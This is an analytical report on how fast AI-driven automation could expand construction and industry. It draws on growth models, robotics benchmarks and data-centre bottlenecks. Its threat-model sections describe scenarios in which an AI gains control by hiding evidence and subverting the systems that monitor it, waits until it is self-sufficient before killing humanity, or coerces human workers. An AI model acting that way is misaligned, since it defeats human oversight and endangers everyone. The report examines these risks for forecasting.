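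The AI Futures Project's newest scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, America and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but the economy still roughly doubles every year and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The group apparently thinks very fast building is possible without superintelligence.

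### How fast could an economy without workers grow?

In 2021 Tom Davidson examined whether AI could bring explosive growth, meaning growth about ten times as fast as today's. The argument for it is that an economy can't manufacture human workers, but if machines did all the work, it could build its own workforce, and each new machine would help make the next. The economists Trammell and Korinek found that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research might not do so by itself. The forecast therefore depends heavily on physical work, including construction.

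Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made a detailed estimate. He sets it out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and in a more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, along with data on the buildings and equipment each one holds. Every good must then satisfy

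x = Ax + Dx + gBx

x is the output of each industry. Ax is what other industries use up, such as the steel in a car. Dx replaces equipment that has worn out. B is the stock of buildings and machines that an industry needs for each dollar of yearly output, so gBx is the output needed to expand that stock at the rate g. Nothing goes to consumers. The g that balances all the industries at once is the economy's fastest possible steady growth rate.

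If robots and computers did all the work, using American production methods from 2017 and no new technology, the economy would double in about a year. Davidson and Rose Hadshar, and separately Epoch AI, got similar results in 2025. This is a much better argument than the one based on the weight of cars, because the tables it uses include the mines, steel mills and power stations.

Construction is the biggest sector in Binder's fastest-growing economy, at 19.5 percent of output compared with 4.7 percent today, but the result doesn't depend heavily on how quickly crews can finish a building. Builders buy materials gradually, so Binder assumes that the average dollar is tied up for about half of the construction time. The doubling times below are calculated from his growth rates for factories that run around the clock and wait about five weeks for equipment.

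| Time to build a factory | Doubling time of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 11 months |
| 6 months | 12 months |
| 1 year | 13 months |
| 2 years | 14 months |
| 4 years | 17 months |

Binder thinks robot crews could build a factory in three to six months, while most now take one to two years. In his model, that speedup shortens the economy's doubling time by only a month or two. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries slows growth more than four-year construction would. After that switch, the doubling time is about 18 months even if buildings take no time to build.

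The model does depend on construction without people. Binder argues that one unautomated task in 20 wouldn't matter much at first, because workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before they ran out. Construction is about a twentieth of American output, so it looks like a good example. But the fast-growing economy needs four times as large a share of it. If people still had to do all the building at today's pace, and every worker in the country became a builder, output could rise only about fivefold before they ran out. That is a little over two doublings. (The estimate assumes that construction has about the same share of workers as of output.)

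Binder's growth figures also depend on keeping the robots busy. Each robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who earns $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks running nonstop, or six months on a single shift of 2,000 hours a year. He writes that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without a significant effect on growth, but at current factory hours his figures show the doubling time rising from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

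Getting to that economy would take several years, because today's economy has few robots and too few machine tools to build them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. A person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), an interview with Binder, objected that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems fair, because Binder assumes an AI that can do all human cognitive work, and he says today's systems are not close to it.

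Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, divides the industrial explosion into phases. In its *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss a phase in which AI directs human workers, then one in which machines build copies of themselves without people, and finally one in which manufacturing places individual atoms. They also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

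Construction robots aren't necessary while AI is directing people, but machines that reproduce without people would need them or something that does the same job. The buildings they put up might be simpler than today's. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* covers why Binder thinks a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. If output doubles every year, a factory built to last fifty years is worth little more than one that lasts ten, and a plain shed is easier for a robot to build than most of today's buildings.

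### Weak links and slow adoption

Other economists expect much slower growth because a few tasks would hold back the rest. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2017. Suppose AI makes most tasks free and unlimited, while people carry on doing the remaining share s, measured by spending, at the same rate as before. In the standard model, output can rise by at most a factor of

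(1 ÷ s)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If people keep 5 percent of the tasks and σ is 0.5, output can rise 20-fold, the same limit that the formula for partial speed-ups gives for a single building. If σ is 0.25, it can rise only 2.7-fold. If σ is 0.8, it can rise 160,000-fold, and at 1 there is no limit. So a fairly small disagreement about σ, which is hard to measure, can separate a modest boom from an explosion.

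Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that hold output back weak links. They found that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people on individual tasks. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports their estimate that automation produced about half of past economic growth. Jones and Tonetti's forecasts vary a lot with the assumptions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a forecast that output will be only 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion will perhaps be detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30 percent, because he thinks automation will come sooner.

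*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an August 2026 reply in World Commerce Review, accepts that bottlenecks are important but argues that AI could overcome them by automating new tasks fast enough. If the feedback is only just strong enough to produce explosive growth, that growth might still take decades to become visible.

Some of the disagreement with Binder is about what to measure. Binder counts physical output, such as steel, machines and buildings, while economists usually value output in money. As goods get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on things that only other people can provide, so the number of factories could double every year while growth measured in money stayed far lower. The physical measure is more useful for forecasting weapons or data centres. But construction is physical work, so if it turns out to be a weak link, it slows growth on Binder's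 measure too.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect slow change for a different reason. They think new AI methods, the products that use them, and the adoption of those products each move at their own pace. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will transform the economy "on the timescale of decades", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique, says the two consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea, and expect people to spend more and more of their working time controlling AI.

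Binder replies that slow adoption could delay an industrial explosion by only a few years. He thinks AI workers would spread the way skilled immigrants do, by taking existing jobs, and points out that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. That uptake is good evidence about software, which a customer can start using in a minute, but weaker evidence about machines that someone has to build, deliver and make room for.

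### Threats that need an economy without people

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, separates limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as the time it takes to build a factory. An AI could therefore become very capable before the physical economy changes much. Whether it would be dangerous at that point would depend on what it needed to do.

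Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, calls an AI self-sufficient if it could keep itself running and growing after every human had died. It would need to run and repair mines, chip factories and power plants, and build more of them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Lee in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra says an AI would seem to need this ability before it could wipe out humanity. The hostile AI in *AI 2027* waits until 2030 to kill humanity, when robots have filled the economic zones and it no longer needs anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives the same reason for that date.

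This reasoning applies to an AI that wants to survive and plans well. An AI that didn't care about its survival, or misjudged how much it depended on people, could act sooner, and so could a person who used AI to cause a catastrophe.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough brains, while Lee thinks their hands are also far worse than ours and that they break down too often. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce the hundreds of millions of robots needed, even after someone builds one that can do what people do.

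Lee also doubts that AI would have workers' unwritten practical knowledge. If everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies would train AI on those jobs because automating them is profitable, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might develop tiny machines inspired by biology, and so do without most of the robots. This is the main way a self-sufficient AI might not need ordinary construction.

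Countries could also use an industrial explosion against one another. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, and a small country with automated factories could out-arm a much larger one. This threat depends directly on construction because the advantage comes from the factories. If building projects take four years, the doubling time is 17 months, and the same lead would still mean about 2.6 times the production.

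Binder also worries about what governments would do once they no longer needed their people as taxpayers or soldiers. He compares such governments to rulers who live off oil revenue and can ignore everyone else. Full automation would make this possible everywhere, but it could begin earlier in a country where a few AI companies paid most of the taxes.

### Threats that use what already exists

In *AI 2027*, people probably lose their last chance to control the AI in December 2027, before the robot build-out starts. The AI gains control by giving good advice, doing favours, hiding evidence and subverting the systems that monitor it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues write that the story would still work if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Slow construction would delay the killing of humans in this scenario, and perhaps give people time to notice, but it wouldn't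 prevent the loss of control.

A small group of people could use AI to take power in a similar way. In the scenario's hopeful ending, some executives and officials consider giving the AI secret loyalties to themselves, so that it would serve them while everyone else came to rely on it. *Introducing AI 2027* predicts that, by default, power will end up with a few dozen technology oligarchs and officials, even if the AI does what it's told. None of this requires new construction. The group might later need robots or weapons to keep power, but if it already controlled a government, it would have that government's existing army and factories.

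Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the weak links that slow growth are also a danger. An economy has to automate nearly all of them to grow much faster, but someone who wants to do harm has to damage only one, for example by using software to attack the financial system. If Jones is right, the bottlenecks that make an industrial explosion less likely could also bring some of the risks forward.

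An AI could also rely on people it had hired, persuaded or coerced, which would make robots less necessary. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She says that if automation cut that to thousands or hundreds, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough to matter in a takeover. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society by telling people what to do through earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, working in mines, in forests and on telephone poles around the world, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

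Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while people do the rest, much as masons did the corners for SAM. If that pattern lasts, the number of people an AI needs would fall for a long time before reaching zero. That number is therefore worth tracking, and Cotra wants someone to count how many people each part of the AI supply chain still requires.

| Forecast or threat | What it assumes about building | What would test it |
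|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | People directed by AI convert factories about five times as fast as in the Second World War | How long a plant takes to convert when AI runs the project, compared with today's six to ten months |
| Denain and Rivière | Ordinary managers build factories in 6–9 months in China and in two years or more in the West | Output of humanoids and reducers between 2028 and 2030 |
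| Binder | Robots do all construction work, but how fast they finish matters little | The share of hours on building sites that still needs people |
| Forethought | AI directs human crews before machines take over | Output per worker on sites where AI directs the crews |
| Jones and Tonetti | Any essential task that people still do can hold back growth | Whether growth speeds up while site work stays manual |
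| Narayanan and Kapoor | Firms take decades to adopt new methods | Years from first pilot to standard practice, for AI software and for robots |
| Extinction by a self-sufficient AI (Cotra) | Machines can run, repair and expand mines, power plants and chip factories | How many people it takes to keep AI systems supplied |
| One country out-producing the rest (Binder) | Automated factories multiply within a few years | How fast a country adds factories that need almost no workers |
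| Takeover through politics, persuasion or software | No new construction | Tests of AI behaviour and security, since construction data wouldn't help |

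## Which of the barriers can better AI remove?

Binder's forecast depends on machines that can do every job on a building site. Robots have become far better at handling objects since 2024, with some of the biggest gains in late 2026. But clumsiness was only one of several reasons contractors gave up on earlier robots.

### How robots learn a task

SAM, Hadrian and TyBot run software that engineers wrote for a single job. Many newer robots learn from examples. Someone steers the robot through a task by remote control, often hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. The model turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

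The creator of a test for humanoid robots thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he "wildly underestimated" what simple equipment could do.

General language models such as GPT-6.2 Astra can also control robots by writing and running code. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can finish real tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers trained beforehand.

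*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) uses an index of robot-control systems in which language models now hold the top two places. It compares the best system at each date with π0, the leader in October 2024. The best system's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. The faster trend could easily slow down, because it is based on less than three months of data and much of the gain came from two models released within about a week of each other.

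### Why these results aren't site work

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a new robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, along with a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that humanoids made by Apptronik picked up loose metal brackets, sorted them and put them in containers with a 96 percent success rate. DeepMind didn't disclose how long the trial lasted, how fast the line ran or how many attempts the robots made, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The success rate could therefore be based on a small number of attempts.

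The brackets are rigid and come in a few known shapes, and the bins stay in one place on a flat floor. On a building site, the material may be wet, bent or buried under another trade's boards. A robot also has to get many steps right in a row to finish a job. If a job takes 20 steps and each succeeds 96 percent of the time, a robot that can't notice and correct its mistakes will complete the job on only 44 percent of its tries.

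DeepMind's results on other tasks were lower. With the new model, success rose from 0 to 93 percent at closing a toolbox, but from 0 to only 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, picked things up from a shelf 76 percent of the time but from the floor only 46 percent, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It unscrewed a light bulb 92 percent of the time, but screwed one in, which is closer to most building work, only 36 percent of the time.

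*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested language models on ten household and light industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practiced each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with the notes and code it had written. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes. It played the toy piano and fitted parts onto a conveyor cart perfectly, and every model could walk to a goal. But in 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The simulation also left out dust, loose cables and wear on the robot.

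Models score lower on real robots but are improving fast. The robotics company XDOF tests models on a two-armed robot, which attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2 percent, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. XDOF expects the test to become too easy for models soon.

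Cost and speed are further behind. On the hardest tasks in another real-robot test, the best language model finished about one in ten, and Playground estimates that each success took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. If the pace of improvement since September lasted another year, the model would finish about nine in ten, at three minutes and $12 each. Computing would still cost $240 an hour, eight times the $30 wage in Binder's example, because the projection assumes only that the model fails less often. Cheaper computing or smaller models built for robots would help. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models that operate robots, also mentions the delay while a model thinks between commands, and warns that language models may be less reliable than established robot systems where safety is critical.

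### Humanoids on building sites

In April 2026 Tilbury Douglas became the first major British contractor to put a humanoid robot on a live project, according to *Tilbury Douglas deploys humanoid robot on construction site* (Pattanaik, 2026). The robot walks around by itself, takes 360-degree pictures and compiles reports. Shimizu's humanoid in Tokyo does much the same. Neither job needs hands, and Spot, a four-legged robot, was already doing this work.

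Research robots have come closer to doing construction work. Syracuse University's *Civil and environmental engineering research team develops humanoid robot* describes a humanoid that reproduced 30 construction skills after watching skilled workers. Reproducing a worker's movements is still a long way from finishing a wall that would pass inspection. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* predicts that the first humanoids on sites will support workers on a narrow set of simple tasks, and notes that other industries have started with predictable places, such as mapped grocery aisles.

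Bricks & Bytes gives two reasons why sites will be slow to get useful humanoids: many sites can't support the network traffic of a remotely managed robot, and there are almost no recordings of construction tasks to train on. Making the recordings may cost less than it sounds. Suppose a building involves 500 different tasks, and each needs 300 demonstrations of five minutes. That's 12,500 hours, or about six years of work for one person. Even if the variety of real sites meant ten times as many hours, a large company could afford it.

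All3, a newer company based in London, is building a robot specifically for assembly. It unveiled the four-legged machine, called Mantis (unrelated to FBR's welding robot of the same name), on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *All3 unveils Mantis, a four-legged building-site robot* (2026) reports that a fleet will start work in Germany in 2027, including on small flats in Koblenz. All3 will use the robots on its own projects, so unlike Construction Robotics it won't have to persuade a contractor to rearrange the site. Its claims about savings are untested.

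### Excavators and solar farms

Small machines that do repetitive jobs have had the most success on sites so far, but that is starting to change (Thibault, 2026, *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*). The change is clearest in earthmoving. Bedrock Robotics fits existing excavators with equipment that lets them dig without an operator. *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) reported in August that the system was working on infrastructure projects for contractors including Sundt and Zachry. The same week, the Swiss company Gravis Robotics, which also converts heavy equipment, raised $200 million with backing from SoftBank (Thibault, 2026, *Autonomous equipment tech firm Gravis Robotics raises $200M*). That is about six times what Monumental raised in July for laying bricks.

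Digging suits robots for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. If a bucket comes up half full, the machine can take another scoop. Satellite positioning works outdoors, and few people are near the machine on a large site. The contractor already has work for the excavator, as it does for Warszawski and Rosenfeld's automated crane.

Few firms in BuiltWorlds' survey use such machines regularly. The investors' report gives a gain of 25 to 40 percent for autonomous kits, which would shorten the installation step by 20 to 29 percent.

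Solar farms suit these machines because crews drive thousands of similar steel posts into open ground and mount similar panels on them in rows. Working at night could bring an even bigger gain. A machine that ran three shifts instead of one would triple its daily output at the same speed, as long as posts kept arriving and someone was there to supervise. The farm would still have to wait for its grid connection.

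Indoor work in data centres is similarly repetitive. Layout and drywall robots are already used there, and other kinds will probably work there before they reach ordinary buildings.

### Barrier by barrier

The table gives a judgement on each barrier, assuming that AI keeps improving but that sites, contracts and laws stay roughly as they are.

| Barrier | Where it appeared | What better AI does | What remains |
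|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Monumental's black bricks, blocked routes for Spot | Removes most of it | Dirty cameras, pipes hidden in concrete |
| Handling materials | Mortar, loose rebar, drywall boards | Eases it, and quickly | Speed, weak hands, reliability over a full shift |
| Planning | Combining the trades' drawings in Los Angeles | Removes much of the office work | Late deliveries, missing information |
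| Changes to the design | Floor printers working from old files | Eases it | Tearing out finished work |
| Hardware price and wear | SAM at $425,000, Hadrian at A$7.8 million | Eases the price | Motors, gears, dust and repairs |
| Utilisation | SAM waiting in Reno | Eases it if one robot can do many jobs | Inspections, drying, travel |
| Approval | Hadrian's glued walls | Mostly leaves it | Officials must still agree |
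| Trust | Pilots that nobody repeated | Mostly leaves it at first | A record of finished jobs |

Perception is the barrier that better AI can most clearly remove, as Monumental's quick fix for the black bricks suggests. Language models have trouble with poor images, though. In a simulated contest that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, all four models scored lower when the organisers added noise or blocked part of the camera's view, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. The worst affected lost nearly four times as many points as the least affected. Dust and glare would cause similar trouble on a site, but engineers can train models on dusty pictures.

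The same contest suggests that robots have trouble with materials partly because they lack knowledge. A model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it easily with both hands once instructed to hold the handles. A smarter model might not need the hint. All four models still did worse than a specialised robot model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring, so general intelligence doesn't yet make up for a lack of practice.

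Better AI could lower hardware prices in two ways. If cameras alone are enough for delicate work, robots can do without expensive force sensors. If one design can learn many trades, manufacturers can build it in large numbers, whereas Construction Robotics built about 11 SAMs. Wear is harder to fix with software. Lee's point that robot hands break down too often applies even more on a construction site, where concrete dust gets into the joints.

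AI may help most by raising utilisation, because a robot that could learn any trade would have far more work in each building than one that only smooths concrete. A $30,000 humanoid that lasted one year would cost $15 an hour, before repairs and supervision, if it worked 2,000 hours. At 380 hours, the estimate for a typical robot today, it would cost $79 an hour, more than most of the workers it would replace.

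Someone would have to own a robot that moves between trades, though, and an average new American house uses 24 subcontractors. General contractors are the natural owners, but they would have to take back work they have spent decades handing to subcontractors.

AI can draft the paperwork for an approval and simulate how a wall will behave, but an official still has to accept the result. Trust may also come slowly, because a robot that can improvise can also make mistakes that nobody tested for. Many pilots don't build trust. The investors' report calls some of them "innovation tourism", which Bricks & Bytes explains as a trial held so that an executive can say the firm tried robots, with no commitment to a second one even if the first works. Such a firm would treat a smarter robot the same way.

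### The three-hour house

Crews without robots have built far faster than any machine described in this report. Austin Vernon's *How to Build a House in One Day* (2023) describes a contest from the early 1980s in which workers built a standard timber-framed house to code, without prefabricated parts, in under three hours. Professionals from every trade had spent months designing the house and planning the work.

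Vernon thinks houses take months to build mainly because of economics rather than building techniques. His figures support this. A modern house needs 1,500 to 5,000 hours of labour, which is an average of only one to four people on site over the 150 working days of the earlier example.

Building this fast takes more labour, however. Fitting 1,500 hours of work into three hours requires 500 people. If each were paid for a full eight-hour day, that would be 4,000 hours, nearly three times what the house needs. Vernon says that many people in the contest stood and watched while they waited to do a few minutes of work, and that it's hard to hire fifty plumbers at once. The contest is also only one case, with a prepared plot and a fixed design.

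AI could make planning much cheaper. Software can already write code and check drawings far better than robots can do simple physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. Some gains that appear to come from robots, such as TyBot's on the Koppel Bridge, may have come partly from better planning. AI is also well suited to the office work of combining the trades' drawings for a floor printer.

TerraFirma, a company led by former SpaceX engineers, raised $115 million for a system that combines AI planning software with a remote control centre for its machines (Thibault, 2026, *6 contech startups net $234M in recent funding*).

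The idle labour would remain, but some customers can afford it. Suppose finishing a data centre a day sooner is worth $5 million to its owner, and 2,000 extra workers cost $500 each a day. The extra crew costs $1 million a day, so it pays for itself if it saves more than one day for every five it works. A family buying a house has no such reason to hurry. So AI that directs people could speed up data centres and factories well before robots can do the building, if enough workers are available and the equipment arrives.

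Vernon expects humanoids to solve the labour problem later, because one robot could switch from carpentry to plumbing and work nearly around the clock. He estimates a hundred of them could build most houses in a day. A hundred robots working 24 hours supply 2,400 hours of labour, so at human speed they could finish the simpler houses in a day and the biggest in about two. Deliveries, inspections and customers would then hold up the work. He suggests keeping one and a half houses' worth of materials on site, having inspectors watch video from the robots, and billing customers for the time their changes add.

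Vernon and the makers of machines like Hadrian disagree about design. Vernon wants robots to use ordinary tools and materials and to do more of the work in sequence, so that each piece can be cut to fit the one before it, even if the timber is warped. FBR changed the wall to suit its machine, and Warszawski and Rosenfeld assumed wider doorways and fewer small rooms for theirs. AI could make it easier to adapt buildings to robots by redrawing the plans around what a particular robot can reach and lift. A repetitive warehouse or data hall could change a lot without anyone minding, but a family might object to a house with no small rooms.

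Power plants have the most to gain from faster construction. Interest can make up half the upfront cost of a nuclear plant that takes ten years or more to build, so Vernon thinks building faster could halve that cost. But he also thinks regulators can easily disrupt tightly planned projects by changing a requirement, because each change forces another round of planning. AI could redo the plan overnight, though crews would still have to remove any concrete that no longer met the rules.

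## How much should the record change forecasts and threat models?

Planners can estimate the cost of a new tram line by adding up the costs of the steps in their own plan, which researchers call the inside view, or by looking at what earlier tram lines ended up costing, which is called the outside view. The inside view is usually too optimistic because planners don't budget for unexpected problems such as strikes or burst water mains.

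Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, turns the outside view into a method called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects finished projects that resemble the new one and uses the spread of their results to estimate the new project's chances. In an early trial that Flyvbjerg describes, the promoters of Edinburgh's second tram line had budgeted about £320 million. Based on earlier rail projects, they needed about £400 million for an 80 percent chance of staying within budget.

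The same method gives a starting estimate for construction robots. Of the 72 robots in Warszawski and Navon's 1996 survey, 18 were still in use, and fewer than ten of those did any of the work autonomously. Without other evidence, a new construction robot has about a one in four chance of staying in use, and at best one in eight if it has to work partly autonomously. The makers of TyBot, Canvas and Okibo each took roughly five to eight years to go from founding to winning a repeat customer.

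### The case for expecting slow progress

More than a century of bricklaying machines and Japan's well-funded programme produced few robots that contractors kept using, so one company's mistakes can't explain the poor adoption record. SAM attracted few buyers despite its large gain in speed. The robots that did spread only measure or mark the site. Problems seem to arise when a machine has to add material to a building where other people are also working, and building factories and power stations consists largely of that kind of work.

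Some published sceptics make similar arguments, including Timothy B. Lee about robots' hands and Potter about the nature of site work. Others draw the opposite lesson from construction. Austin Vernon points to the three-hour house, and D'Amico and his colleagues point to the postwar boom in homes built per worker.

Forecasts based on the record also depend on the choice of reference class. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about the method's validity and where it applies. Excavators and tower cranes took over most digging and lifting, but they don't count as robots because a person steers them. The label also shifts over time, since builders tend to stop calling a machine a robot once it becomes ordinary. Including excavators gives a much more hopeful starting estimate than counting only machines that work unaided. The boldest forecasts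 assume machines that can think as well as a person, and no class of past machines includes one.

### Money, learning and wages

The robot makers had little money by the standards of AI companies. Investors put $565 billion into data centres in 2025, or about $65 million an hour, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the International Energy Agency's latest outlook. FBR's accumulated losses of A$204 million equal a little over two hours of that investment. At Hasegawa's average of 75 million yen each, Japan's 160 types of single-task robot would have cost 12 billion yen in total, or roughly $100 million.

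A large AI company could easily afford to repeat that programme. But more money may not have made the robots succeed, because Japan's contractors spent heavily on the factories they built on top of towers and saw only modest gains.

The old machines also couldn't learn. A robot that can learn new tasks and navigate on its own should suit more buildings and need less preparation, which would ease two of the shortcomings that Japanese developers complained of in 1996. But their most common complaint was too little economic benefit, which depends on wages and idle hours as well as on the robot's skill.

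The record also reflects contractors' expectation that robots would fit in among the existing trades and cost less than workers at ordinary wages. An owner who loses millions of dollars for every day of delay could clear the site for the robots, simplify the building and pay several times the going wage for their work. Japan's factories on towers came closest to this arrangement, but their control software was poor, so their results are weak evidence of how well it could work. Today's data centres are a better test because their owners are rich and in a hurry. These owners still rely mainly on human crews, with robots for layout and some of the finishing. Either robots can't yet do the rest of the work, or labour isn't what delays these projects.

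### Building in wartime

A government, or an AI that controlled one, could ignore profit and suspend the rules. The United States came close to doing this in the Second World War. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in spring 1941 and finished its first complete bombers in autumn 1942. Crews started building the world's first full-scale plutonium reactor at Hanford, Washington, in October 1943, and it was running by September 1944.

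Nobody used construction robots for any of this. The robots' poor record therefore can't show that construction has to be slow.

But wartime projects were fast partly because they had large workforces and priority for materials. Hanford employed about 45,000 construction workers at its peak. In April 1942 the War Production Board, which controlled American industry, banned most building that the war effort didn't need, which left more steel and labour for projects like Hanford. Building the Willow Run factory took less time than getting it to its target of about a bomber an hour, which it didn't reach until 1944. The rules that a government waives also usually had a purpose. Hanford's managers put radioactive waste in underground tanks that the government is still cleaning up.

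An AI that controlled a country would face the same conditions. It could decide who gets the steel, but to get more than the existing mills could make, it would first have to build more mills.

### What holds up data centres

Data centres are the closest thing today to a wartime building programme. Five technology companies now spend more on capital projects, mostly data centres, than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf 2026), a set of IEA slides from June. The IEA's November *World Energy Outlook* projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity by the end of the decade, twice the current level (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Eastmoney reports that investors are likely to spend about $4 trillion on data centres by 2030.

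Kauf lists six bottlenecks that delay data centres: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips, and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Labour on the building site isn't on the list. Extra money doesn't ease these limits quickly. The agency's projection for 2030 stayed close to the one it published in 2025, although spending has jumped since then.

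*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings, gives lead times of two to three years for transformers, five years for gas turbines and one to two years for high-end memory. It also reports that manufacturers are wary of building many new factories. They may fear that the boom will end before the factories pay off. Turbine production is also limited because only a few foundries can make the heat-resistant blades, according to Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency*. The memory shortage will probably last until at least the end of 2027, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which also mentions overloaded planning offices and communities that don't want a data centre nearby.

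The November outlook is mostly a warning about grids. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than the whole area now uses at its peak. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) counts 93 large AI sites with a combined capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. Some developers want to avoid the grid by generating power on site, but they need turbines too, and only 5.6 of the 70 gigawatts they have proposed are under construction.

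Better planning could shorten part of the wait for grid connections. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind and solar farms and data centres, are waiting to connect. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that up to 1,600 gigawatts of this could connect in the near term if operators installed equipment that lets existing lines carry more power and regulators allowed more flexible connections. AI could help with the engineering studies and scheduling, but regulators would still have to change the rules.

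### A gas power station, step by step

Take a gas power station that will supply data centres through the grid. The owner orders the turbine on the first day and waits five years for it. The transformers take three years. Suppose that the grid connection takes four years and the permits one, and that groundwork and buildings then take 18 months, two of them for concrete to cure. Once the turbine arrives, crews need six months to install it and another six to test the plant. (The turbine and transformer times come from the IEA's figures, and the others are assumptions.)

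These steps overlap. The crews finish the buildings after two and a half years and then wait another two and a half for the turbine, so the station opens after 72 months. The only site labour that holds up the opening is the six months of installation. If robots did all the site work ten times as fast, the station would open after 66.6 months, making the project 1.08 times as fast by the formula for partial speed-ups, with p at 6/72 and k at 10. Waiving every permit would save no time, because the buildings would just stand empty for longer before the turbine arrived.

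The next table shortens the other steps as well.

| What else changes | Months to opening, human crews | Months to opening, robots ten times as fast | Speed-up from robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 | 66.6 | 1.08 |
| Turbine, transformers and grid connection take two years each | 42 | 30.6 | 1.4 |
| Those three take six months each, and permits take three | 33 | 13.2 | 2.5 |

Cutting the waits for equipment and a grid connection to two years saves 30 months without robots, whereas robots alone save five. If the queues are gone, robots save almost 20 months. The station then opens in 13 months, less than a fifth of the time it takes today, and testing and curing take up eight of those months.

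In the middle row, site labour makes up 22 of the 42 months, so the formula alone would give a speed-up of 1.9. The real gain is smaller because the robots finish the buildings early and the equipment then limits the schedule.

A factory that needs no new power station would gain more from robots. If site labour took up half of a 24-month Western schedule, robots ten times as fast as the crew would cut the schedule to about 13 months. That is longer than the six to nine months that Denain and Rivière give for the best Chinese projects with ordinary crews. Whatever China does differently would therefore help a Western builder more than the robots would.

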